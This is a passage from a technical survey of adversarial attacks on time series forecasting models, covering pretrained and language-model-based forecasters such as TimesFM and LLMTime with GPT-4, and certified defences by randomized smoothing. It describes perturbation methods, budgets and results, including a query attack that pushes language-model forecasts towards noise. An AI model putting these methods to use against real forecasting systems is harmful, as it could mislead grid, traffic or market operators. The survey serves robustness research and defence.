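The linear forecasters used earlier show when changing only a few readings is effective. The trend forecaster puts all its weight on two readings, so changing those two moves the forecast as far as changing every reading would. When the forecast is the average of 24 readings, changing two moves it only a twelfth as far as changing them all.

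*Learn from Adversarial Examples* compares the two kinds of attack on real data. One is nVita, the black-box attack that searches for a few values to change, here limited to one value per window. The other is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value. The table gives the errors of a convolutional network under a budget of 20% of the range. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of 1.

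| Dataset | No attack | One value changed | Whole window changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German electricity use | 0.591 | 0.917 | 1.298 |
| New Zealand temperatures | 0.335 | 0.488 | 1.071 |
| Dollar–yuan exchange rate | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.132 |
| Oil fund price | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.096 |

Altering one value did almost half as much damage as the full attack on the electricity data, about a fifth as much on the temperature data, and less than a tenth as much on the two price series. The search takes 3.5 to 16 seconds per example on average, depending on the dataset, compared with about 0.004 seconds for the gradient step.

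The single change may not be harder to notice. A routine outlier check would probably catch one reading that jumps by a fifth of the range, while a smaller change spread over many readings might pass for noise. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* concedes that it is hard to tell a tampered series from a noisy one.

### Altering other series

Many forecasting models take several related series as input, so an attacker can try to change the forecast for one series by altering the others. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) did this in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, leaving the record of the target series untouched. Their attack extends the one by Dang-Nhu and colleagues on probabilistic forecasts, and likewise moves the average of the sampled forecasts towards a chosen target. The attacker may alter at most κ series, and no single change may exceed η.

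The limit on the number of series makes the exact problem hard, because the attacker would have to compare a huge number of combinations. Liu and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The deterministic attack runs projected gradient descent on all the series, adds up the absolute changes in each, keeps the changes to the κ series with the largest totals and cancels the rest. This is crude, because the first stage also perturbs the target series, and the changes that are kept were computed to work together with the discarded ones.

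For each series, the probabilistic attack learns a probability of altering it and a normal distribution from which to draw the changes. It keeps the expected number of altered series to at most κ, so a single draw can alter more than κ series.

They tested both attacks on DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR for several series, using 10 series from the electricity data. The model took 96 hours of data as input, and the attacker tried to halve or double its forecast of one client's use in the 24th hour ahead. They measured the damage by quantile loss, which suits a forecast given as a distribution, and averaged it over nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. The 0.9 quantile is the level that use should stay below nine times in ten. At that quantile, each unit by which actual use exceeds the forecast level adds nine times as much to the loss as each unit by which it falls short.

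| Other series altered (κ) | Deterministic attack | Probabilistic attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 |
| 7 | 0.669 | 0.999 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 1.032 |

Altering one other series raised the loss by about 20%. Altering five raised it by 102% with the deterministic attack and by 215% with the probabilistic attack. The smallest increase, 0.056 from the deterministic attack with one series altered, is uncertain because the reported spread of the results was about 0.2.

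These changes were few but not small. Liu and colleagues set the limit η to half the largest value in the past record, so if the largest reading was 100 kilowatts, the attacker could change any hour of an altered series by up to 50 kilowatts. (They state the same limit for the probabilistic attack, but none of the steps they list enforces it.) Anyone watching an altered series would probably see the change, so the attack stays hidden only if the operator checks the target series and not the others.

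The results were also weaker on road traffic data. With two target series, the deterministic attack slightly lowered the loss, from 0.228 to 0.219 when it altered one series and to 0.215 when it altered three. It had to alter five series to raise the loss.

The attacker also has to know how the model combines the series. Liu and colleagues computed a perturbation for one series using a DeepAR model of that series alone, then fed the altered series to DeepVAR. The loss on the target rose from 0.288 to 0.322. When they computed the perturbation of the same series on DeepVAR itself, the loss rose to 0.390, an increase three times as large.

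### One change for each hour

All these attacks treat each window separately. But successive windows overlap, and an hour that appears in several of them has only one reading. Su and colleagues point out that separate attacks generally change that reading differently in each window, so no single altered record could contain all the changes.

Two windows of three values are enough to show the conflict. Suppose that demand in five successive hours is 5.0, 5.2, 5.1, 5.0 and 5.0 gigawatts, and that a linear model forecasts the next hour as

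ŷ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₃

The first window covers hours 1 to 3 and gives a forecast of 5.3 for hour 4, which is 0.3 too high. The second covers hours 2 to 4 and gives 4.9 for hour 5, which is 0.1 too low. An attacker who can change each reading by at most 0.1 wants to push the first forecast up and the second one down.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best change for the first window | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | |
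| Best change for the second window | | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Gradient of the first squared error | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Gradient of the second squared error | | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sum of the gradients | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Shared change | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The windows agree about hour 2 but not about hour 3, which the first attack raises and the second lowers. Su and colleagues rule this out by requiring one change pₜ for each time t, the same in every window that contains it. To choose it, they add up the gradients from all those windows:

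gₜ = Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂vₜ, over every window i that contains time t

In the example, the first window has the larger error and therefore the larger gradient, so the attack raises hour 3. This shared perturbation increases the sum of the two squared errors from 0.10 to 0.40. Lowering hour 3 instead would increase it to 0.32. The sum would reach 0.52 if each window could have its own perturbation.

The full method repeats this over the whole test record. Each window holds 96 readings, so for most readings the method adds up gradients from 96 windows. It can change each reading by up to 10%, in ten steps of 1%. The direction of each step combines the current sum of gradients with the sums from earlier steps. On the ETT data, the attack raised mean squared error by an average of 10.9% across four forecasters, compared with 6.4% for the best of eight earlier attacks. On the electricity data, it raised the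 error by 25.7%, compared with 8.4%.

Su and colleagues fitted the earlier attacks to this constraint by picking one of the conflicting changes to each reading at random. The next table shows how much this mattered for one forecaster, TimesNet, on the road traffic data.

| Attack | Rise in error, separate windows | Rise in error, one change per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 85.9% | 3.8% |
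| Projected gradient descent | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| Attack with a cosine similarity limit | 103.7% | 3.2% |
| Attack that selects windows and a direction | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| Summed gradients (Su and colleagues) | | 15.5% |

Random picking clearly gives the new method an advantage, because the resulting mixture no longer follows any one gradient. It especially weakens the attack in the fourth row, which deliberately leaves some windows unaltered, so a random pick may return no change. A fairer adaptation of the fast gradient sign method would add up the gradients and then take the sign. Su and colleagues effectively tested this when they ran their own method for a single step, which did almost as much damage on the ETT data as the full version. The gap between 10.9% and 6.4% therefore comes mostly from adding gradients instead of picking at random.

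The first column may matter more than the differences between methods. Attacks that could change the same past reading differently in each window roughly doubled TimesNet's error, while the best attack limited to one consistent record raised it by 15.5%. A better method might do more damage under the same constraint, but some of the damage reported in earlier papers probably depends on records that couldn't exist. Su and colleagues also found that all the attacks weakened as the input window grew from 48 to 120 readings, and they suggest that a longer history steadies the forecast. A longer window also puts each reading into more windows, so the attacker has more conflicting changes to reconcile.

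An attacker's access determines whether they can change the same past reading more than once. Someone who falsifies a meter reading as it is recorded can change each hour's value only once. Someone who controls the link between the database and the forecaster could send different past values with each request, though an operator who compared the values sent for the same hour in two requests would find the discrepancy.

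An attacker still couldn't compute a shared perturbation in time to use it on a live system. The sum for one reading includes a window that ends 95 steps later, and the loss for that window uses the true values of the 96 steps after it. With hourly data, the attacker would need the next 191 hours of readings, almost eight days' worth, before choosing how to change this hour's. The method is useful, however, for finding a model's weak points in old records.

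### Attacking as the data arrive

*INTARG*, by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, considers attacks on a live forecasting system. The attacker has full access to the forecaster but keeps only a limited stretch of recent data, with each new reading replacing the oldest. The forecaster is a convolutional network that predicts household electricity use one minute ahead, and a second model supplies a prediction interval around each forecast. The attacker alters the data, using an ordinary gradient method, only when the interval is among roughly the widest tenth of recent ones.

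Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report that attacking fewer than 10% of time steps produces errors up to 2.42 times higher than those from a rival attack that is used about as often but ignores the intervals. They don't report the forecaster's error without an attack, so this figure doesn't measure how much the attack increases it.

The results at different budgets suggest what the clean errors were. On data from 25 houses in Austin, Texas, the basic iterative method gave these errors:

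| Budget ε | *INTARG* | Rival attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.268 | 0.140 |
| 0.15 | 0.289 | 0.177 |

Extending a straight line through each column to a budget of zero gives an error of about 0.22 for *INTARG* and 0.06 for the rival. If that is roughly right, the forecasts *INTARG* selected were already more than three times as inaccurate as the rival's before anyone altered the data. The attack with ε = 0.05 added about 0.02 to the error, compared with 0.04 for the rival. The other two gradient methods in the study lead to almost the same estimates. So the figure of 2.42 probably reflects the choice of difficult moments, such as peaks in demand, more than the damage the attack did then. Errors at peaks may well matter most, but measuring the attack's own contribution requires subtracting the error on unaltered data at the same moments.

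The selective attacks were also harder to detect. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the French household record, with the fast gradient sign method and ε = 0.05, the score was 0.369 for the rival attack and 0.165 for *INTARG*. On the Austin data the difference was often small, such as 0.261 against 0.232 for the iterative method.

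In a live attack, the gradient of the error still depends on the next minute's true reading, which isn't available yet, and the description of *INTARG* doesn't explain what the attacker uses instead. If the perturbation covers the whole input window, as it usually does in these gradient methods, the attacker also has to rewrite minutes the forecaster has already read, which is the inconsistency Su and colleagues object to.

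### Who can change the data

The remaining constraint is access. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, argues that earlier studies of traffic forecasts assume an unrealistic attacker, who can alter a large share of a city's road sensors even though each one requires physical or network access. The attack by Liu, Liu and Jiang alters only 10% of the sensors at a time, but it ranks the sensors again for each forecast, so the attacker may need access to many more over a day.

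Earlier studies also measure an attack's success by the average error over the whole network, but someone who wants to clear a route or send traffic past a shop cares about one road. When Zhang attacked a stretch of five sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, one forecasting model's error there rose from 1.9 to 6.1 miles per hour. Averaged over all 325 sensors, that increase is less than 0.1 miles per hour if the other forecasts stay the same.

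Zhang also rejects the budget ε for sensors, because an attacker who controls one can report any value the device could produce. The danger for the attacker is reporting a value that is inconsistent with neighbouring sensors. Zhang's attack therefore doesn't limit the size of a change. It pushes the forecast towards a traffic jam, with penalties for altering many readings, for differing from neighbouring sensors and for abrupt changes over time.

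In one example, the attacker lowered the readings on a stretch of motorway and at the adjoining sensors from 68.7 to 58.6 miles per hour, which looks like the start of ordinary congestion. The forecast fell to 31 miles per hour, while the true speed was 68.1. At the forecast speed, a five-mile journey would take 9.7 minutes instead of 4.4. On data from Los Angeles, however, the attack gave one model an average error of 105 miles per hour, which implies forecasts of impossible traffic speeds that any operator would reject.

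Zhang compared several ways of choosing the five sensors, and the most damaging ones required no knowledge of the model. Choosing the sensors with the most connections on the road network, which anyone can read off a public map, did the most damage in three of four tests, ahead of a choice based on the gradients of a substitute model. In the fourth test, a random choice did the most damage.

The usual road sensor is a wire loop in the surface that registers passing vehicles. Zhang writes that electromagnetic interference can make it register a vehicle that isn't there, or miss a real one, without anyone touching it. Judging by their titles, the three studies cited for this are about analogue sensors and temperature controls, so they show that the technique exists but not that anyone has used it on a road. Zhang also cites research in which false data fed to a traffic signal system caused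 congestion.

The clearest case outside a laboratory is a 2020 artwork in which Simon Weckert used 99 smartphones to create a false traffic jam on Google Maps. He needed no access to Google's computers because the service relies on data from its users' phones. But the false jam appeared on the map of current traffic, not in a forecast, and Weckert didn't need to compute a gradient to create it.

Access to other data is limited in different ways. A customer can tamper with an electricity meter, as people have long done to avoid paying, but one household barely affects the forecast for a city. The 2019 attack on load forecasts altered temperatures from an online weather service, which could affect every forecaster that uses it. The attack on GenCast requires control of a satellite, and Mahendran and colleagues report that nobody has observed such an attack on an operational weather system.

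Market prices are unusual because an attacker can change them by trading. Liu and colleagues suggest that someone could mislead a forecast of one share's price by buying or selling other shares. This would cost money, and a great deal of it if prices had to move by close to half their value, as their experiments allow. It would also produce real prices rather than false records, so a forecaster that responds to them may be responding correctly. Courts have convicted traders of spoofing, or placing orders they intend to cancel in order to move a price. These convictions show that people will manipulate market data for profit, but not that they target forecasting models.

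Doubts about whether an attacker could alter the input probably explain part of why attacks on forecasting models are less studied than attacks on image classifiers. Someone who sends a spam email or uploads a picture controls the whole input and has an obvious reason to alter it. A forecasting model's input comes mostly from its operator's own instruments, and without a known attack on such a model, operators have had little reason to ask for research.

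The same doubts explain much less of the gap between forecasters and time series classifiers, because attackers on classifiers also need access to the data. An attacker on a heartbeat or engine classifier has to gain access to somebody else's sensor, and the seller in the Coffee example has to gain access to laboratory measurements. Researchers still attacked classifiers on 85 datasets at once, and the early work on forecasters mostly assumed full access and left the question of how to get it for later. A classifier often reads a finished recording, while a forecaster's attacker has to act before the outcome is known. This makes a realistic attack on a forecaster harder to design, but researchers only began to insist on such realism after they had published many attacks without it.

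## Attacks on large pretrained forecasting models

Foundation models can forecast a new series without further training, which lets many users share one model. Google trained TimesFM on 100 billion values from real series and published the trained model, so a power company and a hospital can forecast with the same parameters.

Publicly available weights make white-box access much easier to get. An attacker can download the same model the victim uses and compute gradients locally, without querying the victim's system or training a substitute. The attacker still has to alter the victim's data, and a perturbation computed for one user's input window may not work on another's. If a user has trained the model further on private data, the parameters differ, and the attacker has to rely on perturbations transferring from the public model.

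Some models are available only through a paid interface. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, paid $99 a month for up to 10,000 queries to TimeGPT, a commercial model from Nixtla. At that price, an attack that needs 500 queries costs about $5.

### Six models and a joint budget

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues attacked TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. Each model used its published parameters and read the latest 128 values of a series. The eight datasets covered solar power, electricity use, transformer readings, weather, road traffic, computer systems, retail sales and births.

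The attacker had to respect two limits at once:

‖δ‖₀ ≤ r · L and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε · var(x)

‖δ‖₀ is the number of readings the attacker changes. With r = 0.25 and L = 128, the attacker can change up to 32 of the 128 readings, by default the most recent. The second limit ties the size of each change to the variance of the window. The main results are averages over 16 budgets, which combine r and ε values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

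Limiting changes to ε times the variance is awkward because variance has squared units. If demand has a standard deviation of 2 gigawatts, its variance is 4, and ε = 0.5 allows changes of up to 2 gigawatts. If the same data are in megawatts, the variance is 4 million, and the same ε allows changes of up to 2 million megawatts. The limit makes sense only for series rescaled to a standard deviation of about 1, where ε is the number of standard deviations by which a value may change.

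Even then, the budgets are large. In a daily cycle shaped like a sine wave, one standard deviation is about 35% of the distance from trough to peak, so an attacker with ε = 1 and r = 1 can move every reading by about a third of the daily range. The smallest ε allows changes of about 9% of that range. The attacks on wind power forecasts, by comparison, changed each wind speed by at most 0.15 standard deviations.

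The white-box attack was projected gradient descent with 300 steps. Zhang and colleagues also tried two methods for attackers who can only query the model. One of these, zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the gradient one reading at a time, using two queries per reading. Its limit of 500 queries was enough to cover the 128 readings only about twice, which may be why it was the weakest attack.

The other method, SimBA, adds a small pattern to the input and keeps the change if the attack's objective improves, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient. Otherwise it tries subtracting the pattern, and if that doesn't help either, it moves on to the next one. Wavelets, which are short waves confined to part of the window, did more damage as patterns than slow waves or changes to single readings.

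### Relative error deviation

To put models with different clean errors on one scale, Zhang and colleagues defined the relative error deviation (RED). For an untargeted attack it is

RED = (E′ − E) / E

where E is the clean error and E′ the error under attack. In the trend example, the error rose from 0.6 to 2.7 gigawatts, so RED is 2.1/0.6 = 3.5. A score of 0 means that the attack had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it doubled the error. Whenever an attack raises the error, the Performance Robustness Score from the wind power study equals exp(−RED) for the same error measure.

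The attacker doesn't know the future, so the search pushes the forecast away from the model's clean forecast. But the scores must measure error against the true future, because the clean forecast would have zero error against itself. The table gives the lowest and highest RED across the eight datasets. The error used in RED is the total absolute error divided by the total of the true values.

| Model | Projected gradient descent | SimBA |
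|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM's highest RED, 48.79, came from the solar data and means that its error under attack was almost 50 times its clean error. TimeMoE's RED on the same data was 0.65. Multiplying a model's clean error by 1 + RED gives only a rough estimate of its error under attack, because both numbers are averages.

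| Model, solar data | Clean error | Error under gradient attack | Error under SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.36 | 17.9 | 1.45 |
| TimeMoE | 0.41 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| UniTS | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Moirai | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Chronos | 0.50 | | 0.82 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.92 | | 2.43 |

An error of 17.9 means the forecasts miss by about 18 times the actual output. Solar plants usually average more than a tenth of their capacity over day and night, so many of these forecasts are probably higher than the plants could produce. An operator would have good reason to distrust such forecasts.

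A low clean error inflates RED, as it does other relative measures. The gradient attack raised TimesFM's error from 0.02 to about 0.6 on births and from 0.91 to about 14.2 on computer systems, yet RED was about twice as high on births (30.28 versus 14.59). Zhang and colleagues warn that RED can overstate an attack in this way, and they also plot absolute errors.

This inflation can't explain why TimesFM did so much worse than the others on the solar data, because the four models that faced the gradient attack had similar clean errors. But it does affect the ranking under SimBA, where TimesFM had a RED of 3.03 and TabPFN-TS had 1.64, even though TabPFN-TS had the larger error under attack.

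### Models with weak gradients

TimeMoE's low scores under the gradient attack are not good evidence of robustness. SimBA did more damage to the model on all eight datasets, and an attacker with full access could run SimBA too.

TimeMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a gate sends each part of the input to a few of many small sub-networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gate disrupts the gradient. The gradient reflects only the sub-networks used for the current input, and a larger change to the input may activate others.

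Zhang and colleagues ran only query attacks on Chronos and TabPFN-TS because, they say, both models sort values into bins before processing them. A tiny change usually leaves a value in the same bin, so the gradient is zero, as it is for a decision tree. An attacker could try replacing the bins with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Until someone tests such an attack, Chronos's moderate scores are weak evidence of how vulnerable it is in the worst case. TimesFM also looks only moderately vulnerable when judged by SimBA alone.

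UniTS was fairly robust to both kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training on several tasks at once, but it also differs from the other models in design, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

### Scaled, flipped and drifting forecasts

For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues built each target from the model's clean forecast ŷ:

tₕ = a · ŷₕ + c(h)

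Here h is the step of the forecast, a is a fixed multiplier and c(h) is an amount that can vary from step to step. A demand forecast of 31, 29 and 28 gigawatts shows what the four kinds of target look like:

- Scaling by a = 0.5 gives 15.5, 14.5 and 14.
- Flipping with a = −1 gives −31, −29 and −28, which makes sense only for a series centred on zero.
- Drifting with c(h) = 0.1h gives 31.1, 29.2 and 28.3.
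- A local offset changes only chosen steps, for instance by raising the last value to 30.

For targeted attacks, RED instead measures how much of the distance to the target the attack closes, so a perfect hit scores 1. Against TimesFM, the gradient attack closed between 58% and 80% of the distance for scaled, flipped and drifting targets, but only 27% to 47% for local offsets. Larger budgets helped up to a point, after which the attack could overshoot the target.

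Against TimeMoE, local offsets scored as low as −3.85, meaning the forecast ended almost five times as far from the target as it began. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to these models smoothing over their context, which makes it hard to change only one stretch of a forecast. The measure probably contributes too, because a local target matches the clean forecast at most steps, so the starting distance is small and any stray change has a large effect on the score.

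An attacker who changed nothing would have scored 0, so a score far below that shows that the search failed, and it may be weak evidence about the model. SimBA's score of −5.07 against UniTS is especially odd because SimBA keeps only changes that improve its objective. That objective may have differed from what the score measured.

### Recent readings, longer windows and larger models

To find the readings that matter most, Zhang and colleagues ranked the readings in each window by the size of their gradient and recorded the top 25. Readings close to the start of the forecast appeared most often. An attacker therefore gains most from changing the newest readings, but has the least time to prepare those changes. Moirai also had sensitive positions that recurred across datasets, possibly because it processes the series in fixed blocks.

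Longer windows improved clean accuracy but made the attacks stronger. When the window grew from 128 to 512 readings with r = 0.5, the error under the gradient attack rose more than sevenfold. Part of the increase comes from the larger attack budget, since half of the window is 64 readings in the first case and 256 in the second. Su and colleagues found the opposite for smaller models when each reading could have only one altered value.

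Larger versions of a model were generally more vulnerable to gradient attacks. TimesFM was an exception, as the version with 200 million parameters was more vulnerable than the one with 500 million. Zhang and colleagues think the larger version looked more robust because its clean forecasts were poor. Under query attacks, size made no consistent difference. Short forecasts tended to have a higher RED than long ones, perhaps because long forecasts have larger clean errors.

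### Language models as forecasters

Some forecasting methods use a model trained on text. LLMTime writes past readings as a string of digits and has a language model continue the string. Time-LLM converts a series into a form that a language model can process and trains only the conversion. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, presented at AISTATS in 2025, attacked both. It tested LLMTime with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral, and Time-LLM with GPT-2. It also tested TimeGPT, which was trained on time series, and two smaller models, iTransformer and TimesNet.

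The attacker can only query the model and tries to make its forecast resemble random noise. The method adds a small random signal θ to the input x and measures how the distance from the forecast to the target t changes:

g = [L(f(x + θ), t) − L(f(x), t)] / θ

The numerator is a single number, and the division gives one value for each reading. The attack then uses only the signs of g, so it is choosing between two perturbations, one with the signs of θ and one with all of them reversed. If θ brought the forecast closer to the target, the attacker should keep its signs, but the printed update reverses them, presumably by mistake. Each round needs only two queries, but the attacker learns only which of these two random perturbations is better.

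Every model took 96 values as input and forecast the next 48. The attack budget was 2% of the dataset's mean. The table shows how much the mean absolute error rose under attack and, in brackets, under random noise of the same intensity.

| Dataset | LLMTime with GPT-4 | TimeGPT | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer readings, ETTh1 | 15% (5%) | 3% (1%) | 4% (−1%) | 5% (0%) |
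| Transformer readings, ETTh2 | 22% (13%) | 5% (1%) | 4% (2%) | 2% (0%) |
| Istanbul traffic | 56% (11%) | 1% (0%) | 4% (2%) | 2% (1%) |
| Weather | 27% (6%) | 65% (0%) | 23% (19%) | 7% (0%) |
| Exchange rates | 31% (20%) | 51% (12%) | 18% (10%) | 5% (6%) |

The paper concludes that forecasters based on large language models are generally less robust than the smaller models. The figures support this for LLMTime with GPT-4, which had a larger rise than both smaller models on every dataset. TimeGPT was clearly more vulnerable only on weather and exchange rates, and it was the least affected of the four models on traffic.

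The attack usually increased forecast error more than noise did, but LLMTime with Mistral, for example, had a larger error on the weather data under noise (0.066) than under attack (0.062). Noise improved some forecasts, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

A 2% budget also allows more noticeable changes in some series than in others. Major exchange rates usually move by less than 1% a day, so a record that jumps up and down by 2% would look strange. The same change to hourly traffic could easily pass for normal variation. This may be why, on exchange rates, noise alone raised the error of all four models in the table.

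The project page *Attack LLMs in TS* lists a follow-up attack that changes only some time steps. Ma and colleagues tried this kind of attack on TimesFM with hourly electricity demand from northern Illinois. Changing all the readings raised the mean absolute error from 0.257 to 0.425, and changing only 40% of them caused 87% of that increase, raising the error to 0.403.

### Later tests of pretrained models

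Ma and colleagues also ran gradient attacks on the 500-million-parameter version of TimesFM with the same data. At a perturbation scale of 0.2, projected gradient descent raised the mean absolute error from 0.257 to 0.665, a RED of about 1.6. Zhang and colleagues' lowest RED for TimesFM under such an attack was 14.59.

The two groups used different versions of the model and different budgets, but the goal of the attack may matter just as much. Ma and colleagues pushed every forecast towards 0. Their reported errors imply that they had rescaled the data to a variance of about 0.8, so 0 was probably close to the average reading. A model that always forecast the average would then have a mean squared error of about 0.8, so pushing forecasts towards 0 could not raise the error much beyond that. The attack raised TimesFM's error from 0.182 to 0.673, which is most of the increase that this target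 allowed.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing*, Achar (2026) attacked the pretrained model TimesFM 2.5, which was given an input window of 1,024 values. Achar split the window into four equal segments and altered only the one with the highest gradient sensitivity.

In November 2026, Shi, Sun and colleagues used the two-query method against TimesFM and Time-LLM in *Detect, Repair and Audit*. They measured the changes by relative squared error, the squared change to a series divided by the original's squared deviation from its mean. Replacing every value in a series with the series mean would score 1. On the northern Illinois data, the altered inputs scored 2.42, so a typical change was about 1.6 standard deviations, far larger than the term "small perturbation" suggests.

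By this measure, the forecasts changed less than the inputs. TimesFM's forecasts scored 0.66 against its clean forecasts, and Time-LLM's scored 0.83. Shi and colleagues also tried GenIAS, a program designed to generate realistic anomalies. The inputs it generated scored 11.54, and the forecasts scored 1.28 for TimesFM and 10.42 for Time-LLM. On another electricity dataset, TimesFM's forecasts changed more than Time-LLM's under both methods, with TimesFM's scores in the thousands. Relative squared error can become very large when the original series is almost flat, so these scores don't necessarily mean very large changes in electricity use.

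Pretrained models also differ in how they handle random noise. *EIDOS* (2026) reports that Chronos-2 was more accurate than the new EIDOS model on clean data but lost accuracy faster as the noise grew. When the noise reached 0.8 standard deviations, EIDOS was more accurate.

### Comparing large and small models

TimesFM's almost fiftyfold increase in error is not directly comparable to the 10.9% average rise that Su and colleagues found for four smaller forecasters on transformer data. Su and colleagues limited each change to 10% of the reading and allowed only one altered record for all windows. Zhang and colleagues attacked each window separately, with changes of up to one standard deviation if the data were rescaled. The two groups also used different datasets, window lengths and error measures.

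The reported damage to the same model can vary widely with the attacker's budget and the error measure. Suppose a model repeats the last reading as its forecast and misses by 0.5 standard deviations. An attacker who can change that reading by 0.1 standard deviations in the harmful direction raises the absolute error to 0.6, an increase of 20%, and the squared error by 44%. An attacker who can change it by 1 standard deviation raises the absolute error to 1.5, an increase of 200%, and the squared error by 800%.

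A fair comparison would test large and small models on the same windows with the same budget, and would use several attacks on each so that a model with weak gradients isn't mistaken for a robust one. The AISTATS study used the same budget for both groups, but its attack was weak and its results were mixed.

The tests by Zhao and colleagues are better matched, although they concern sensor and system faults, not attacks. Averaged over the datasets, TimesFM's squared error under these faults was 555 times its clean error. The ratio was 512 for Chronos and 366 for Moirai, and the highest among the 18 other models was 301. Low clean errors don't fully explain these high ratios, because the three foundation models also had the largest absolute increases in error, between 152 and 165. The largest increase among the others was 128, for the method that repeats the last value.

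A few extreme cases dominate these averages, however. When Zhao and colleagues ranked the 21 models by their median relative rise in error, iTransformer was the least robust, and Moirai came tenth.

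## Defences and guarantees

A failed attack shows only that one method of attack did not work. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke most of the heuristic defences proposed for image classifiers. Some researchers therefore look for a robustness certificate, a proven limit on how far the output can change under any perturbation up to a given size.

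### A certified radius for a classifier

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the original classifier on many such noisy copies, and outputs the class that comes up most often. Let p be the probability of that class on a noisy copy. With two classes, Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed output stays the same for every perturbation with

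‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the norm of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With more than two classes, the radius is half of σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is for the most common class and p_B is for the runner-up.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that would produce the same p. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The worst classifier for this shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Even this classifier keeps its majority class until the shift reaches the radius, but it can change class beyond that, so p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius.

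For the three-reading classifier used earlier, with score s = −x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 1, noise with σ = 0.1 gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.245. About 79% of noisy copies of the winter day with a score of 0.2 therefore still come out as "winter", and the certified radius is 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.082, which equals the distance from that day to the decision boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves any linear classifier unchanged and certifies the true distance to its decision boundary.

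For a deep network, p must be estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen high probability. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet photographs, the classifier that Cohen and colleagues tuned for a radius of 0.5 was certifiably right on 49% of images and right on 67% without an attack. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

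*Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) applies certificates of this kind to time series classifiers, which also output a class. The certified radius applies to the change across the whole series, so a limit on each reading has to be converted. If each of n readings can change by up to ε, the Euclidean norm of the change can reach ε√n, so protecting a day of 24 readings against changes of 0.1 requires a radius of 0.49. *Position* (2025) describes Cohen and colleagues' approach as the best performing way to certify a smoothed classifier, but argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

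### A tolerance in place of a class

A smoothed forecaster averages the forecasts for many noisy copies of the record. There is no class for it to keep, so someone must first decide how much movement is acceptable. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, let the user set a tolerance τ and certify a radius within which the smoothed prediction moves by less than τ:

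R = σ · √log(1 + τ²/C)

C is the variance of the original model's outputs across the noisy copies. A model whose outputs scatter widely gets a small radius.

Take the trend forecaster ŷ = 11x(t) − 10x(t−1) with σ = 0.1. The noise gives its outputs a variance of 0.01 × (121 + 100) = 2.21. With a tolerance of 2 gigawatts, the certified radius is 0.10, while the true one is 0.13. Zhang and Frank close such gaps by also measuring g, the length of the smoothed prediction's gradient. The largest possible shift at radius R is then

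√(C − σ²g²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R · g

For a linear model C equals σ²g², so the first term disappears and the certified radius is exact.

However, smoothing does not protect this forecaster. The noise averages out, so the forecast is still 7.0 gigawatts, and an attacker with ε = 0.1 can still move it by 2.1 gigawatts. The certificate measures this weakness but does not reduce it. In a deep network, averaging can help more because it smooths out sharp reactions to particular inputs.

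Zhang and Frank tested their method on images. For a network that estimates the rotation of a handwritten digit, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, their average certified radius was 0.210. An earlier method called α-smoothing, which estimates how often noisy outputs fall in an acceptable range, averaged 0.120. For a network that estimates a person's age, with a tolerance of six years, their method averaged 2.152 and α-smoothing averaged 0.817. α-smoothing gave no certificate for 59 of the 100 photographs.

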